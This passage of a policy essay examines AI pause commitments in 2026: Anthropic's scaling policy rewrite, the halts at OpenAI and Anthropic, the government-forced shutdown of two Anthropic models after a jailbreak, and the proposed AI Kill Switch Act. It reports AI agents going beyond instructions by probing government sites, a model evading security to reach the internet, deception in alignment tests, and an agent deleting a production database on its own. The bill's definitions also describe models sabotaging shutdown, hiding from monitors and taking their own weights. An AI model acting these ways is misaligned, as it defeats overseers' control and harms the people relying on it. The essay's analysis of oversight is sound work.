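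Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

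Unlike the government in the flood-plain example, Anthropic abandoned its plan before the time came to carry it out, when it could foresee the burden. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen. Anthropic had kept the pledge in May 2025, when the burden was manageable.

One threshold was already close. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that such rulings were becoming harder to make with confidence and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to produce an argument that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, which concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI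 progress. (Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.)

A better argument for the change is that the pledge was distorting Anthropic's own judgment. Williams and Freund note that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any pledge has this flaw if the company it binds also interprets the test results. Having an outsider judge the results would have been another remedy, and would have kept the requirement for safeguards or a pause.

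### What the current policy promises

An appendix on competitors contains Anthropic's remaining promises to delay. They apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
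| Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix does not cover the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, in which it is level with several rivals and one of them is careless. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Outside the listed situations, it may go ahead even if it finds that the industry's models pose a high absolute risk, by arguing that its own models add relatively little. It must then publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

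Anthropic has revised the policy four times since and has not restored the pledge. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the clarifying sentence, which says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the situations in the appendix. The sentence states no condition, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it. Version 3.2 did more for accountability, because it let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

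Versions 3.3 and 3.4 mainly adjusted definitions. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, addressed a case in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slow down, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold for automated research, because the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The reasoning is coherent, but the company decided the question in its own favour one week before the cut-off date for its August risk report.

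Anthropic can also amend the policy quickly. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic has to publish them only by the day they take effect. Under a two-year delay like the one Kydland and Prescott suggested, the February rewrite would not take effect until 2028.

### Whether anyone was entitled to rely on the pledge

Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. They say its employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that outsiders should hold it to that. Some also say that people chose jobs partly because of the pledge.

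Defenders of the rewrite concede that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. But they say a voluntary pause was never a main goal of the policy, which was meant to make the company treat safeguards as urgent and to give legislators tested practices to copy. They say they always expected a new kind of risk policy to change radically, and that they have seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. Critics answer that a company hasn't committed to a conditional pause if it can rewrite the condition at any time, and that removing the pledge is very different from adjusting safeguards.

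The exception in the footnote only partly supports the defenders. A careful reader could have learned from it that the pledge was conditional, but Anthropic did not invoke it in 2026. The company replaced the policy instead, which it could have done with or without the exception. Williams and Freund also find that the company let people go on believing the pledge was binding.

They nevertheless ended up fairly positive about version 3.0, after a negative first reaction. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. In their view, using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the open withdrawal and value the regular risk reports and public list of safety goals that came with it.

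Williams and Freund's comparison openly assumes that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If that is right, little was lost, but the loss is larger if there was a real chance of a pause, because a leading company halting its own work would have been a credible warning. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on will not get the same reaction. They also worry that some of the 11 companies that had adopted similar frameworks will weaken them without publishing more in return. They suggest modest promises that Anthropic could still have made, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

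### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies' commitments had similar exceptions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI could lower its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival, so the least careful company could in effect set the minimum for OpenAI.

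Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not list the steps it would take before departing from its own protocols.

These clauses seem to conflict with the same companies' public promises. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Anthropic's current policy allows it to proceed at a high absolute level of risk, which looks inconsistent with that promise. The company could correctly reply that each signatory decides what counts as intolerable, but this discretion makes the Seoul promise very hard to break.

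### The halts of 2026

Companies did halt work in 2026, and the halts differ in whether a rule set in advance required them.

| Announced | What halted | What prompted it | Did a preset rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | Some training at OpenAI | An autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up | Possibly, since a model may also have reached a threshold |
| Late September | Training of OpenAI's latest models | Misbehaviour by its AI agents | OpenAI cited none |
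| 28 September | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | It missed company standards, which OpenAI applied itself |
| 30 November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Management wanted better security and alignment | No |
| 30 November | Use of new Anthropic models to improve their successors, for 14 days each time | The end of a model's training | Yes, a new and experimental one |

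OpenAI's summer pause came closest to testing a preset trigger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), published the same day, links the pause to the attack in its headline. Under the 2025 framework, a confirmed Critical rating would have required a halt. But the evidence was preliminary and the attack had already happened, so it is impossible to tell whether the threshold alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

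OpenAI also began to rewrite its framework after Astra neared the threshold, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The rewrite may well make the framework stricter, but both leading companies have now revised or begun to revise their main safety policy as their models approached its demanding levels.

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Within hours it paused training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) instead attributes the pause to an internal model that had got around security safeguards to reach the internet without permission.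 Both may have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition outsiders cannot check. It also said it expected to pause again in future.

Three days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would replace management's case-by-case decisions with a standing requirement. However, OpenAI was still working on the rule and described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

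The same day, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This looks like a trigger working as intended, although OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and could have waived the result. The commercial loss was also limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

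Safeguards that let work continue can set research back more than a short halt would. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that overhead applied to all of a company's research and its computing budget were fixed, the company could do about 83% (1/1.2) of the work it did before, losing about two months' work over a year. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the containment, testing and monitoring that models go through between research and release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

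### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but in November it delayed pretraining by six weeks, to January, without a trigger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. Amodei says that no incident, or credible worry about one, prompted the decision. Nothing in the appendix on competitors appears to have required the delay.

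Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same estimate, the appendix's promise to delay while Anthropic leads would rarely require more than a few months. Lifland, however, estimates that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. They can both be right, in which case Anthropic would lose some sales and everyone else would gain very little extra time.

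Some commenters on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic gave up even less by delaying. One suggested that the company might just have finished a round of pretraining and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably say so. The staff transfers are harder to dismiss. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

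The 14-day wait is closer to a conditional pause commitment. The trigger is the end of training for a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic then stops using that model for research on better ones. But Anthropic decides which models qualify, and the work resumes after two weeks whatever the tests show. Two weeks is also far too short for an outside review like the one METR did of the July models.

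The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the wait is trivial. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, a number he considers optimistic. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. Lifland's estimate was lower still, at about two weeks. Amodei calls the wait a "first small step" and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so he and Häggström disagree less about its size than about whether Anthropic should do more alone.

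Häggström holds that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post makes the opposing case. A company might believe that AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then, by its own estimate, lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

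That calculation assumes the rivals would ignore the halt. Suppose instead that it had a probability q of leading everyone to stop, and that a general stop raised the chance of a good outcome to 95% (an invented figure). Stopping alone would then be the better choice if

0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

which requires q to be above about 57%. Few people at Anthropic seem to think a halt would be that persuasive. Defenders of the February rewrite expected that one would make the company look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. Those who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise the alarm presumably think the 80% is too high, or, like Häggström, reject this kind of calculation.

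### Commercial pressure

Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its public offering, which gave it many new shareholders to answer to. The company also faced pressure to slow down. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

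Responsible conduct can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and that rivals become much more interested in a practice once they lose candidates over it. He also says the company has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. On this view, a short, well-publicised delay may bring benefits that partly offset the losses. A long one probably would not, because researchers who want to work on the best models would eventually go elsewhere. Lotz notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

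Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares kept climbing after their early rise and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, their highest close since the listing, according to 정 (2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. The gain added about $190bn to the company's market value in a day.

Other factors may have contributed to the rise, however. The shares had fallen below the offer price the week before, which attracted bargain hunters. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which may have impressed investors more than the delay did. Other technology shares rose too, with Alphabet up 7.4%. A one-day move this large would hide any plausible loss from a six-week delay, so it is weak evidence of how investors would treat a six-month halt. More evidence may come soon, because Anthropic has said it could extend the delay if it is not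 satisfied with its progress by January.

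## What happened when the US government forced AI models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone less than five hours later. No earlier pause commitment required this. The government improvised from export control law an emergency shutdown power, meaning legal authority to order a model restricted or switched off. The case shows how quickly a government can halt a model in service, but these two had been in service for only three days.

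### From release to shutdown

Anthropic's Mythos models are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April the company gave the first one only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

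Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also describes a dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

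The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found one in Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon and at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

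Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. In both accounts, the informal approach failed. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21pm, and by about 10pm both models were offline.

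Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

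### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The next day, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined a meeting at the Commerce Department, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, but many security experts say no AI model has such guardrails.

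Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that he left out Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government could vet its users one by one. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

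On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. But Lutnick's terms went well beyond the jailbreak. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists promises to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for future models. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. These measures may all be sensible, but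 a government that sets the conditions for resuming only after the halt has begun can ask for more than the original danger requires, because the company loses money every day it refuses.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser, made most of the government's public case. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. An official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they were below Mythos's level.

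Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the results were commonplace. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was disproportionate. She said the researchers had asked questions that software defenders normally ask.

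Anthropic's first account was less complete than its second. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the model identifying minor, previously known flaws and did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic's later comparison with other models is still strong evidence that this jailbreak added little danger, and the government has published nothing to rebut it.

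Both sides may have been partly right. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so officials could reasonably worry more about what the next jailbreak might extract than about what Amazon had extracted. Anthropic said that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. On this reading, the two sides disagreed about how likely and how damaging a future failure would be, which Amazon's report could not settle.

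The government never officially published the order, the evidence behind it or any technical analysis. Bloomberg obtained the first letter and published it on 16 June. According to Anthropic, officials had supplied only verbal evidence by the night of the shutdown. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

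### How export controls became a shutdown tool

Export controls normally concern goods, software and technical knowledge that could help a foreign military. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a licence before a company sends such an item abroad. The "deemed-export" rule extends this to technology shared with foreign nationals inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer who is not a US permanent resident, the law can treat that as an export to Canada.

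BIS usually makes rules publicly and invites comments. It can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. In August 2022 BIS used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Kessler said other departments do not necessarily review these letters as they do licence applications, and no such review took place in June.

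Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which an expert told Reuters the department had never used. The other is a rule about items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

The argument that export controls apply is weakest for remote use. A customer who sends a prompt to Fable 5 gets an answer, but the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

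Commerce could answer that access lets a rival copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It would be odd if the possibility of slow copying counted for AI models but not for ordinary software.

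A better argument for the order might be that the regulations cover some of the models' answers. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and Lutnick aimed his order at the models as a whole. Another difficulty is that the order applied to every country, including allies, while the military intelligence rule concerns only a short list of countries.

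Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic still complied within hours and negotiated, while a customer challenged the letter in court. Anthropic had reasons to avoid a legal fight because it faced penalties and was preparing to list its shares. The government withdrew the controls a week after the customer sued, which left little time for a judge to rule. If the government used this power for a longer halt, a developer with more to lose from complying would probably challenge it in court.

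Export controls are also poorly suited to a pause. The shutdown was global only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that could do so might obey a similar order while still serving Americans. It could also continue training, and its American researchers could use the model to build a stronger one.

### What users lost and what they did

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The best-documented loss is Legion's, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion sued on 23 June, saying it had instantly lost the newest tool at the centre of its development and calling the harm "existential". Legion argued that a company that falls behind in such a fast-moving field cannot catch up. It also claimed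 a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion was seeking an injunction, so it had reason to stress the harm, and it could hardly have depended on Fable 5 for long.

Businesses could switch to an older Claude model or to a competitor's, but they first had to find out where they were using the withdrawn ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to look for connections inside sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows, some of which might have switched to the newest model automatically. It also recommended checking whether customer contracts or sector rules allowed the replacement. There is little public information about how many firms took these steps or how much work they lost.

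Foreign governments had fewer options. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a questioner asked ministers whether dependence on US companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to develop its own AI. The halt gave governments a reason to rely less on US companies, but they had no way to do so in the short run because building a rival model takes years.

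Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, expects careful buyers to respond by splitting work between suppliers and keeping backups, which she counts as a tax on productivity. Those backups would also make the next halt less disruptive. But Fable 5 came back in less than three weeks, so some users may conclude that waiting out a halt costs less than preparing for one.

### The other powers already on the books

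Before 2025, the Institute for Law and AI surveyed existing laws that a US government could use to track and license advanced AI. The table follows the order of usefulness in its memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The ranking is for general oversight, so a highly ranked power would not necessarily let the government shut down a running model quickly.

| Existing power | How the government might use it to halt AI work | Main obstacle |
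|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Direct chips away from a developer, or order it to put other work first | Presidents have used the act mainly to increase production |
| Export controls | Require a licence for foreign access | Remote use may not be an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Prohibit dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency | The act exempts information and "informational materials" |
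| Conditions on federal funding | Forbid recipients to release models that have not passed a review | A developer can give up the money |
| Federal Trade Commission powers | Sue over an unfair or deceptive practice | Cases are slow and concern one company at a time |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close computers or data centres as devices that emit radio-frequency radiation | Courts may reject the reading, and no president had tried it |

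The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, was the first option considered because the government was already using it to collect safety test results from AI companies. Trump rescinded the executive order behind that programme in 2025. The act's power to allocate materials and facilities appears strong as written, but no president had used it since the Cold War. The last renewal recorded in the memorandum ran to September 2025, though lawyers still discussed the act as an option in 2026.

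Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may suit a pause better than the Act's better-known provisions. It protects companies from antitrust suits if they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. The Institute suggests that AI companies could use it to agree on a pause, or on a set pace for increasing the size of training runs. The government could not use it to force an unwilling company to join.

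Of the two emergency statutes, the economic powers act covers only dealings with foreign countries or their nationals, so it shares the main limitation of export controls. The Communications Act could in theory be used to shut down the computers themselves, for Americans and foreigners alike, but that power comes from a clause about devices suitable as aids to navigation, and the Institute thought the government was unlikely to use it. The Federal Trade Commission has gone furthest in practice, since some of its settlements required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. Deletion is more drastic than a pause, but it comes only at the end of an enforcement case.

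Later legal opinion was no more encouraging. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered whether the president could force developers to submit models for vetting. They dismissed the two emergency statutes fairly quickly and thought the Defense Production Act an unlikely basis, so they proposed a voluntary testing period. Export controls were not on their shortlist, though the Institute had expected new uses of them. Commerce used export controls five weeks later, which suggests that a survey of existing powers is a poor guide to what an alarmed government will try.

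### A fast halt with no published standard

Lutnick's first letter specified what had to stop and the penalties for continuing. It gave no trigger that other developers could check their own models against, and it left the restriction in force "until further notice". On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent him a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. The settlement produced no public answer to these questions.

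The shutdown still put pressure on other developers to cooperate with the government. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show new models to officials before release. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

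This kind of discretion lets officials respond to dangers that no legislator foresaw, and it keeps developers from aiming just below a known threshold. But it also makes reporting a weakness riskier for companies, and safety testing depends heavily on such reports. Amazon's warning led to the withdrawal of a product in which it had a large financial interest, and Maldonado fears that companies will share less if disclosing vulnerabilities leads to recalls.

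Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first measure. The scale would be a better trigger than an official's alarm, but someone independent of the companies drafting it would have to do the scoring.

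Maldonado wants the government to copy the way the software industry handles security flaws. Officials would disclose the problem to the developer confidentially, set a deadline for repairing it, and escalate only if the repair failed. They could restrict one ability or one group of users before withdrawing a whole model. This would have helped in June if Anthropic's account of the 90-minute deadline is right. If Sacks is right that the company refused to act, a longer window might only have delayed the argument over how serious the problem was. A statute, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, could specify who settles that argument and how quickly. It would also have to specify whether the model stays online in the meantime, since that choice would favour either the developer or the government.

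## What would a shutdown law written in advance contain?

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or switch off an AI model, and the model would stay off while the company appealed. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), Lieu calls those controls a blunt trade instrument and writes, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) described the Commerce Department's June order as an abrupt de facto licensing regime and also called for federal legislation.

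The bill, H.R. 9917, has not passed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Lieu joins the leadership of a Democratic House.

### Whom the bill covers

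The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to AI systems whose development took more than $100m of computing power at US cloud prices. If an hour on one data-centre chip costs $2 and yields 1.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations, as a rough guess, $100m buys 50 million hours, or about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. By Anthropic's account, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so some of the most capable models in the world could fall below the threshold. The bill doesn't specify whether experiments and failed training runs count towards the total. As computing gets cheaper, a model of a given size becomes less likely to qualify.

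A company comes under the bill only if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500m from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means one particular model, no model could qualify in the year of its release. Fable 5, which had been out for three days when the government acted in June, would have been exempt. The sponsors presumably mean all of a company's large models, but a developer facing a shutdown would have an incentive to argue for the narrow reading. The Secretary could close both gaps when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

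Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build a full shutdown capability into models costing more than $100m to train. Requiring this capability is also the more popular part of such a law. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported making companies keep a working off switch. Whether a cabinet secretary should be able to use it is a separate question.

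### From incident to order

The Secretary's power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", which is any of four events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100m of economic damage.
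- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by loosening its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second event requires any harm. Lieu mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April after deciding to fix a problem by itself. An official could plausibly call that a loss of control, and agents probably do smaller things of the same kind every day. Companies would have to report each covered incident within 15 days, so the department could receive many reports about trivial events.

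The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The text lists steps milder than a shutdown, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, but only as things the Secretary must consider when writing rules for companies. The clause on emergency orders doesn't require the Secretary to try them first, although Lieu describes the response as graduated, with a shutdown only when milder steps would not be enough.

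Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Once the company receives the order, it must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not respond within five days, the request is considered refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

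On this timetable, a company that received an order on 12 June would have had the Secretary's final answer by 19 June, while Anthropic's talks with the government lasted until the end of the month. But the bill gives these rights only to the company. A customer such as Legion, which sued in June over losing Fable 5, would need another legal basis for its claim.

A company could be fined up to $20m a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2m a day for other violations. The larger fine would ruin a company earning $500m a year, or about $1.4m a day. But a company earning more than $7.3bn a year from a model, or $20m a day, could pay the fine and keep some of the revenue. In the earlier example of a $60bn halt, the penalty had to exceed $50bn, and fines of $20m a day would take almost seven years to reach that amount. The fine alone would therefore not deter the largest developers. The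 Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would openly defy a judge.

### Two incidents the bill might not cover

The bill's definitions poorly fit both the June shutdown and a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, although Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both.

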